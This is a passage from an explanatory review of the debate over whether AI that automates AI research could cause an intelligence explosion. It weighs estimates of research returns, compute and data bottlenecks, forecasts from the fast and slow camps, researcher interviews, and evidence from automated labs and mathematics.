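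His result still allows extremely fast growth. If each loop took three months, and the first doubled capabilities, the second multiplied them by 4 and the third by 16, growth would be far faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in literal infinity. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, so his result is a strong argument against an explosion in their sense. Chan and colleagues use the term to mean only that years of advances would take months or less, which a few very productive loops could achieve.

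### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at frontier companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold. His efficiency figure comes mainly from the decline in computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science.

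Tadepalli also compares his estimate with earlier ones. They come from Eth and Davidson, from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
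| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The studies are also less independent than they appear in the table. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024.

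Small differences in r matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden, who also modelled the initial jump in research speed and how far software is from its limits, guessed that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress, at today's pace, in under a year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

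The underlying data are poor. Published rates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's efficiency figures cover April 2024 to November 2025, while his staff figures mostly start in late 2022, so his ratio compares different periods. Staff numbers are also a crude measure of research effort, since they leave out the chips staff use.

Even a correct historical estimate of r might not hold in the future. All the estimates cover years in which people did nearly all the research and computing power grew very fast, whereas the argument for an explosion applies them to AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips. The value of r might also fall as the remaining ideas get harder to find, and the acceleration would last only as long as r stayed above 1.

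### Computing power for experiments

The calculation with r treats chips only as a way to run AI researchers, but the researchers also need chips for their experiments. Testing the removal of near-duplicate pages required two small training runs. A million AI researchers could propose a million such filters in a day, but most of the proposals would have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Companies therefore already had plenty of uses for their chips before AI researchers arrived.

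Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion is possible only if research labour can readily replace computing power. Researchers can sometimes run fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, so more AI labour can help even when chips are scarce. But if every advance takes a fixed amount of both labour and computing power, extra researchers soon add nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour replaces computing power from changes in their relative prices. Their results ranged from no substitution to easy substitution, so the data do not settle the question.

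The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest training runs. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments do have to grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion.

The reply is that more research could make small experiments better guides to what works at full size. AI researchers could also save computing power by catching bugs before a run starts or stopping hopeless runs early. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the company had come to value extra AI labour highly compared with other uses of its chips. But the share may have started near zero, and OpenAI did not say how large it had become.

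A harder version of the objection concerns the computing power for training the models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better methods had improved the efficiency of initial training by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times a year at small scales. Some improvements therefore reach their full benefit only as training runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only as far as the available computing power allows. Automated researchers could then keep inventing excellent methods while the models stopped improving, because no company had enough chips to use those methods. Past data could still show r well above 1 in that case, since computing power was growing throughout the period.

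Computing capacity worldwide grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in money that buys more of it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software as only one of three feedback loops, and AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. These gains in computing capacity would ease the bottleneck, but too slowly to contribute much to an intelligence explosion that had to happen within months.

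### Tasks that resist automation

The usual way to calculate r assumes that AI already does all the research. Critics who expect Amdahl's law to hold reject that assumption. They think AI will keep improving at tasks that someone can specify and check, but that messy tasks, with vague goals or results that are hard to measure, will still require people.

Tadepalli's model covers the period before full automation. He separates two kinds of progress that r alone does not distinguish. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power produces. A model without this distinction implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In Tadepalli's example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first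 GPT models, which is hard to believe.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs fast progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little compute, but the tasks left to people still limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

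His model also shows how an explosion could happen even if people always keep some of the work. With unlimited AI labour and an automated share α, research can run faster than people alone could manage by at most:

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

As in METR's formula, σ measures how well one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, the limit is Amdahl's ceiling, which is 5 when 80% of the work is automated. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit for the same 80% is about 62. The ceiling also rises whenever AI learns to do more tasks, so the outcome depends on whether it rises fast enough.

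To estimate how fast AI is automating work, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combined this with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set and calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of this growth that came from more computing power, he found that capability was improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency was improving barely fast enough.

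He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in only 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The more useful result is that uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. On his numbers, people worried about an explosion should pay less attention to the tasks AI still cannot do and more to how quickly it becomes cheaper to run.

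This calculation does not rule out stubborn tasks, however, because it uses a task's length as a measure of its difficulty. It relies on 96 tasks, mostly in software, that people could time. Deciding whether a surprising result justifies a larger experiment may take a senior researcher twenty minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of coding. If the remaining work is hard for reasons other than its length, AI with a longer time horizon will automate much less of it than Tadepalli assumes.

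He also leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But his model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it never reaches full automation and doesn't account for an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any person.

### GovAI's case for an explosion

In a paper GovAI published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues make the fullest recent case that an explosion is plausible. They consider four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time whatever the researchers do.

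Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. They also cite a 2026 economic model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even though some hard tasks lag behind. They admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will lag or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

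Data could also run short. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers now get around this by using reinforcement learning to train models on their own attempts. Chan and colleagues expect the same approach to work for AI research, where an agent can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improved. Fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

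They have no direct evidence about slow processes, the main one being the months-long training run. Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting over, or by finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. Nobody knows how much time either method can save.

The paper argues only that there is a coherent route to an explosion and that the evidence does not rule it out. This is weaker than showing that an explosion is likely, because every friction would have to be overcome at about the same time. Tadepalli's simulations included just two conditions, and requiring both still lowered the odds. Efficiency grew fast enough in 56% of runs and capability in 85%, but both did in only 49%. On the other side, Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they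 worked at a tenth of the speed, so it would be surprising if a vastly larger and faster workforce made little difference. The comparison is reasonable, but losing most of a workforce can slow progress more than adding the same number of people speeds it up, especially when the new workers must share the existing supply of chips.

### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

The best recent argument against an explosion comes from Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine researchers from METR and several universities. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the human workforce and the supply of computing power stopped growing now, and found that it probably would not.

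The test measures the strength of a feedback loop with three links. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase the amount of effective research, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of these links, and progress sustains its own acceleration only if that product is greater than 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past data that the link from research to algorithms is about 1 and the link from algorithms to capability is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would need to have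 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that point had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers any time. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. The true figure is probably below 9%, because the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and faster staff do not increase a company's supply of chips.

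This is good evidence that the loop was too weak on average over that period, but weaker evidence about its strength now. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Replacing the value of 1 for the link from research to algorithms with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models would lower the threshold to about 8%, although the two studies may not measure research effort in the same way. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains have not yet reached the necessary level, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

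Forecasts from before these calculations were sceptical but not dismissive. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts do not contradict each other, because Clark was predicting full automation, which could still end in a fizzle.

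Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where a fair test takes far more. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be rapid while the cost of that process falls towards zero, but the total cost can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and while it lasts it could look just like the start of an explosion.

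## Why new evidence may not settle the disagreement

Toner and colleagues report, as a key finding of the workshop, that it will be hard to tell from evidence in advance which of two groups is right. One group expects rapid progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. The other expects slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas. Each group's assumptions let it treat a result that seems to contradict its view as a temporary departure from the course it expects. A growth spurt that looks like the start of an intelligence explosion is one example of this difficulty. Toner and colleagues therefore warn that such an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

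### The two camps

Toner and colleagues cite one text for each view. Their example for fast progress is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI to speed up its own research. The scenario tracks the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so it is a stricter measure than coding speed.

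In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By then OpenBrain's newest model designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, it relies on compounding gains. The authors thought progress in this later period could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

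*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main case for slow progress, which they restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, and that several slow steps separate a new capability from its effects. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. An AI system cannot remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system.

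Narayanan and Kapoor fit awkwardly into the group that expects a plateau. They write that they are not predicting that progress will hit a wall, and that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their main claim is about deployment, so most evidence about capabilities does not bear on it. In their view, neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. They do name recursive self-improvement as a development that would make them more likely to be wrong.

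The two sides also disagree about which questions matter. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the reply mostly talked past them. Recursive self-improvement is central to their opponents' case, but they had barely mentioned it because they do not think it would lead to superintelligence.

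### What both camps expect

*Common Ground*, the joint essay that grew out of the workshop, lists eleven points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, who attended the workshop, brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft. Many of the points concern the years before "strong AGI", which the essay defines roughly as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Both teams agree that AI will remain a normal technology until then. They also agree that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else will become the bottleneck, and overall progress will speed up, but not dramatically.

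Both teams also think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Both expect strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely".

Most news in the next few years will therefore fit both views. Even a failed forecast may not help to choose between them, because both teams may have made it. For example, both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and AI's results in mathematics during 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious.

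A record benchmark score would not settle the disagreement either, because the teams interpret scores differently. *AI 2027* treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model can beat people on such tests and still be unable to replace them at work. The essay ends by calling for measurements that would show early which of the two futures is coming, and its authors said they were working on some together.

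### Trouble with a mouse and keyboard

Toner and colleagues illustrate their claim with two examples. In the first, frontier models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, which people find easy. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the screen, and predicts that performance will catch up quickly once it improves.

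Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* connects this disagreement to an old problem in the philosophy of science. Any prediction depends on background assumptions as well as on the theory, so when a prediction fails, a defender can give up an assumption and keep the theory. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the fault lay in Newton's theory. Nobody could have known beforehand whether to revise the theory or a background assumption.

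The astronomy example also suggests a way to settle the disagreement. Proposing an unseen planet adds a claim that people can check by looking for it. The tooling explanation can also be checked, because it implies that a model will do much better when developers give it better software and leave the model itself unchanged. If the real problem is limited intelligence, better software should help little, and the model should fail again when it has to use an unfamiliar program. A rising score on a computer-use benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right, because companies usually improve the model and its tools together.

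By late 2026 the example had also become much less relevant to AI research, because coding agents could run experiments through written commands instead of a mouse. High computer-use scores would not settle the longer dispute either, since both sides expected AI to do well on benchmark versions of everyday errands but still fail at the errands themselves.

Reliable everyday use would be stronger evidence. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test specifies a date and a type of product, but people could still disagree about what counts as "working".

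### The growing share of automated tasks

The second example is one of success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic writes that this trend, taken far enough and given enough computing power, points to a system that designs its own successor, though the company does not consider this inevitable. On this reading, each automated task speeds up the automation of the next. A sceptic can reply that AI has taken over tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only brings researchers sooner to the tasks that are hard to automate.

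The fullest defence of the sceptical reading is *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025) by Steve Newman, who co-wrote the CSET report. An engineer who writes the code for one part of a large project also learns something about the problem. After twenty such lessons, she may rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody accumulates those lessons.

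Newman compares two projects of his own. In 2005 he and two friends spent about four months building Writely, which became Google Docs. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they appeared. His next company, Scalyr, took about 100 person-years. He had to find patterns in a month of faults so that one change would eliminate a whole category of them, and the company had to choose a new strategy after its largest customer left. He writes that his 2005 self could never have done this, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way. He concludes that AI able to manage a one-year project will still struggle with much larger ones.

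Newman then turns the argument into a forecast. When he wrote, AI succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about two hours. A hundred person-years is 200,000 working hours, which is between 16 and 17 doublings from two hours. If the task length doubles every seven months, AI would reach hundred-person-year tasks around the beginning of 2035, and Newman adds a few years for reliability. If it doubles every four months, AI would reach them in the early 2030s. He warns that the forecast depends on one graph from one study.

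The weakest part of the forecast is its threshold of 100 person-years, at least for AI research. A reader who works on language models replied that a typical research project in that field takes three or four months and even major ones rarely take more than nine. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in late 2025. With the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used, the horizon would reach about 450 hours by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher. That is nearly three months of full-time work, close to the reader's typical project. Reaching Newman's threshold would take more than three further years. The same trend therefore supports either side, depending on how large a project AI has to manage.

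The total share of automated tasks is therefore a poor guide. The tasks that people named as difficult beforehand, such as choosing which question to study, are more informative. If AI has only been automating the easy tasks, people should keep doing the difficult ones while the total rises and then levels off. AI should take over the difficult tasks too if its progress is going to continue.

### How far one observation should move opinion

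Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a piece of evidence should count:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the fast view is right ÷ chance of it if the slow view is right)

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They start from even odds, which means a 50% chance that the fast view is right.

| Observation | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Ratio | New odds for the fast view |
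|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps expect it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.125 to 1 (53%) |
| The camps rate it differently | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| The same, after the slow camp revises its estimate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 (55%) |

About twelve independent observations of the first kind would have the same effect as one of the second, but such observations are rarely independent. A dozen benchmark records, for example, may all come from one new model. The last row shows what worries Toner and colleagues. If sceptics decide after a surprising result that it was fairly likely all along, it loses most of its force as evidence. They may sincerely believe this, so the best protection is for both sides to write down their estimates before the result comes in.

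A person's initial estimate also matters. Someone who gave the fast view only a 1% chance would move to about 4% after the same observation that took the undecided person to 80%. They would still disagree, even though both had responded correctly to the evidence.

Evidence can still influence people on both sides, and forecasters on the fast side have changed their minds. When *AI 2027* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By November 2025, according to *Common Ground*, events and a better forecasting model had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revised in the other direction after finding that forecasts made in January 2026 for software engineering already looked much too conservative a month later. These forecasters changed their dates,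 which is a much smaller change than switching to the other side.

### Observations that would separate the camps

Open-ended research is a promising place to look for evidence. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a team from Princeton University, CSET and other institutions gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

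Sceptics would have predicted this failure, but it is only weak evidence against the fast view. *AI 2027* also describes the AI of 2026 as excellent at well-specified coding and poor at long tasks. Suppose success had a 30% chance under the fast view and a 5% chance under the slow view. Success would then have multiplied the odds for the fast view by six, whereas failure reduces them by only about a quarter. The experiment was worth running mainly because it might have succeeded, and sceptics would find it hard to explain agents that succeeded on a larger set of papers.

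Bold forecasts have the same asymmetry. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR saw a 10% chance of full automation by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it almost no chance will have done only slightly better than she did. If she gave the same forecast every year, it would take six or seven years in a row without full automation to halve the odds in favour of her view.

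The research multiplier in *AI 2027* could be more decisive. Both camps expect some acceleration, so a multiplier of 1.5 would be weak evidence for either side. A threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, without a matching increase in computing power, would be hard to reconcile with the slow view. But the multiplier is hard to measure. Transformer notes that even Anthropic finds it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models have crossed the company's thresholds for AI research.

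Evidence for the slow view would build up more gradually. If AI did nearly all the engineering for several years and the pace of progress barely changed, the fast view would become hard to defend. In the meantime, nobody can tell whether there is no bottleneck or it just hasn't begun to slow progress.

### What researchers said would change their minds

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. After a participant made a prediction, the interviewer often asked what would change it, and 22 transcripts contain an answer or a milestone to watch for.

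The most common suggestion was progress in coding, which came up eight times, often with METR's time horizon as the measure. Demonstrations, such as an AI system that trains a model by itself, came up five times. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that AI has since passed some of the milestones, including top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He still describes researchers as divided over whether improvements will compound. He did not interview the participants again, but results that both camps expected would not settle their disagreement.

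Some of the other suggestions would be stronger tests of the views. A researcher at a large technology company said he would take the explosion scenario more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. A doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Both tests concern the quality of ideas. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

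The group was split on the main question. By Field's count, 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Sixteen of the 25 voiced some doubt about the "recursive" part, though only two clearly dismissed it. These counts are approximate, because one person developed the categories alone, the AI model Claude sorted participants into positions for the charts, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. The paper's abstract also says that 17 of 25 expected advanced research models to be increasingly reserved for internal use, while its main text gives the figure as half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

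Participants attributed the divide between companies and universities partly to who joins each and partly to what they see there. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, where they watch models exceed expectations. One former company researcher said that insiders remember earlier objections that turned out to be wrong. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that they have seen many promises about AI fail. Sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress.

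That second difference could grow. Twelve participants thought that companies would keep their best research models to themselves to stay ahead of competitors, and ten pointed out that serving customers uses chips that could go to research. Ten also mentioned that companies need revenue and investment, which pushes them to release their models. If the first two considerations outweigh the third, a large acceleration could be obvious to a company's researchers while outsiders are still arguing over what its older, public models can do.

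## From automated AI research to effects on the wider world

Toner and colleagues describe a second disagreement, about how much else an AI system that ran all of a company's research could do. This disagreement would remain even if everyone at the workshop accepted that AI research will become highly automated. Such a system would be very good at writing code, processing data, running AI experiments and finding better algorithms, but developing a drug or managing a factory requires other abilities as well.

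Some participants thought it was obvious that AI this good at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. One reason to think so is that a system able to train new models could train one for a job it could not yet do itself. Others expected AI research skills to fall far short of that unless companies paid to gather data and adapt their systems to each new field.

### Learning a new task from little data

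Sample efficiency is how well an AI system can learn a new task from limited data. Suppose a chemical plant has records of 200 failed batches. A highly sample-efficient system could learn from those records why batches fail. A less efficient one might need 200,000 records, far more than the plant will ever produce. Toner and colleagues note that artificially generated data can sometimes make up for a shortage of real data.

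In his newsletter Import AI, Clark describes a test of this ability from materials science. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material and the results of one heating experiment, and it can design four more. It must use the results to work out how the material conducts and stores heat, state how uncertain its answers are, and predict the result of a measurement it isn't allowed to make. An agent that needed a thousand heating experiments would fail this test, even if it wrote code very well.

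"Last-mile" data is the task-specific data a system needs to do a real-world task well. Frontier AI companies have plenty of it for AI research, because their staff produce it every day, but much less from farms, hospitals or factories. Toner and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's engineers, who worked directly with Iowa farmers on a project with the machinery maker John Deere. A company could therefore automate all its research and still lack the data to use the resulting systems elsewhere.

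Some of the missing knowledge is not in any database. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of knowing how to get a line of cells to grow. Agents can also lack simple facts about a workplace. A scientist who worked with a team of AI agents at Stanford told The Stanford Daily that they had little information about what equipment was in his laboratory. Scientists can write some of this down in instruction files for agents, or give them old laboratory notebooks, but people often cannot explain skills they have learned through practice.

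AI researchers work on improving sample efficiency, and a more sample-efficient system needs less last-mile data. Automated AI research might therefore reduce this obstacle, but it would have less effect on how long an experiment takes.

### Twelve rounds an hour or twelve a year

Serial experimentation means using the result of one experiment to design the next. In many fields, even the best experts cannot find answers by reasoning alone, so progress depends on how many rounds of trial and error they can complete in a year.

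Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows how short a round of AI research can be. In each round, an agent changes the code that trains a small neural network, trains the network for exactly five minutes and checks its score. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, which would be about 105,000 a year without a break (12 × 24 × 365).

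OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robotic laboratories, ran a similar loop in biology to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed the recipes, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports six rounds in six months, a rate of 12 a year, compared with 12 an hour for the software loop.

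GPT-5 caused little of the delay. It took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The reactions took about 20 hours. The rest of each month included a good deal of human work, such as buying ingredients and improving the cell extract, as well as running dozens of plates of samples. The table compares the actual pace with two hypothetical ones.

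| Type of round | Time per round | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute training run | 5 minutes | 105,120 |
| Protein synthesis, counting only reaction and analysis | 21 hours | 417 |
| A laboratory test that takes three weeks | 21 days | 17 |
| Protein synthesis at the actual pace | About a month | 12 |

Perfect automation could therefore have made this project up to about 35 times as fast, but the software loop would still have completed 250 times as many rounds. Cell-free synthesis experiments are also among the quicker ones in biology, because nobody has to wait for cells to grow.

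A laboratory can partly compensate by running many tests at once. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different recipes over the six rounds, or about 59,000 a year, more than half of what the software loop would manage. Running many tests at once helps much less when researchers first have to discover what is wrong than when they already know what they want to compare. In the first round, identical reactions gave very different results, so Ginkgo's staff changed several ingredients to make the robots' measurements more precise. Testing more recipes in that round would only have produced a larger amount of unreliable data.

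AI research has slow rounds of experiments too. Researchers cannot use a five-minute run to answer every question about a model that takes three months to train, and larger experiments have to share limited computing power.

### When simulation and robots help

Simulation can remove the wait if the simulator is accurate about what the experiment is meant to find out. Toner and colleagues point to robotics, where developers already train systems for many tasks in simulation. The risk is that a system learns to succeed in a simulation that differs from the real world. In the heating test that Clark describes, the agent also gets a simulator, which may be wrong in ways the agent is not told about. For example, the real sample may contain a glued joint or lose heat through its sides. The agent has to notice the mismatch from a few real measurements.

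Automated laboratories, also called self-driving labs, still run real experiments, but robots do the physical work. They remove most of the delay when people were causing it, the steps are standard, and a machine can read the result. They cannot make cells grow faster or reactions finish sooner. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, says they suit only some fields and are expensive to build. They also take time to build. Scientific American reports that a 97-robot laboratory Ginkgo will build for the US Department of Energy should open by 2030.

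In the most complex demonstration of 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoDNA laboratory stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that AI agents planned and coordinated the 11,382 hardware operations this took. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its reagents, restocked it and dealt with a few equipment failures. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals.

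Robots can also produce wrong data quickly. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems, and an agent that relies on such data will base its next round of experiments on an error. Google's researchers had a related problem when their agents searched for molecules that bind to the protein myoglobin. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports that the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not recognise the target. The agents then changed their design rules, and the next round went better. People still reviewed the designs and supervised the robots.

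### Mathematics and algorithms

The clearest successes outside AI research in 2026 came in fields where answers are easy to check. In mathematics, a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. By August, AI agents were solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems each month, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Clark reports a mostly automated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. Claude also improved a longstanding lower bound on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. In February, mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that no model could have trained on them. Google DeepMind reports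 that its system Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result.

A computer can often score an algorithm too. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve generates many candidate algorithms for a problem, keeps those that score highest and builds the next batch from them. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve has improved the analysis of genomic data and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open Erdős problems. In materials science, someone still has to test its best candidates, for example by making a promising catalyst and measuring how it performs.

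These results show that AI systems good at AI research can also be good at other things, but they are weaker evidence that skill at AI research carries over to an unfamiliar field. Developers train their models on mathematics, partly because the answers are easy to check, so the models may be good at both subjects because they were trained on both. Mathematics and algorithm design also share the main advantages of AI research, since the work consists of text and code and an agent can try again immediately. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer.

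### Results from the laboratory

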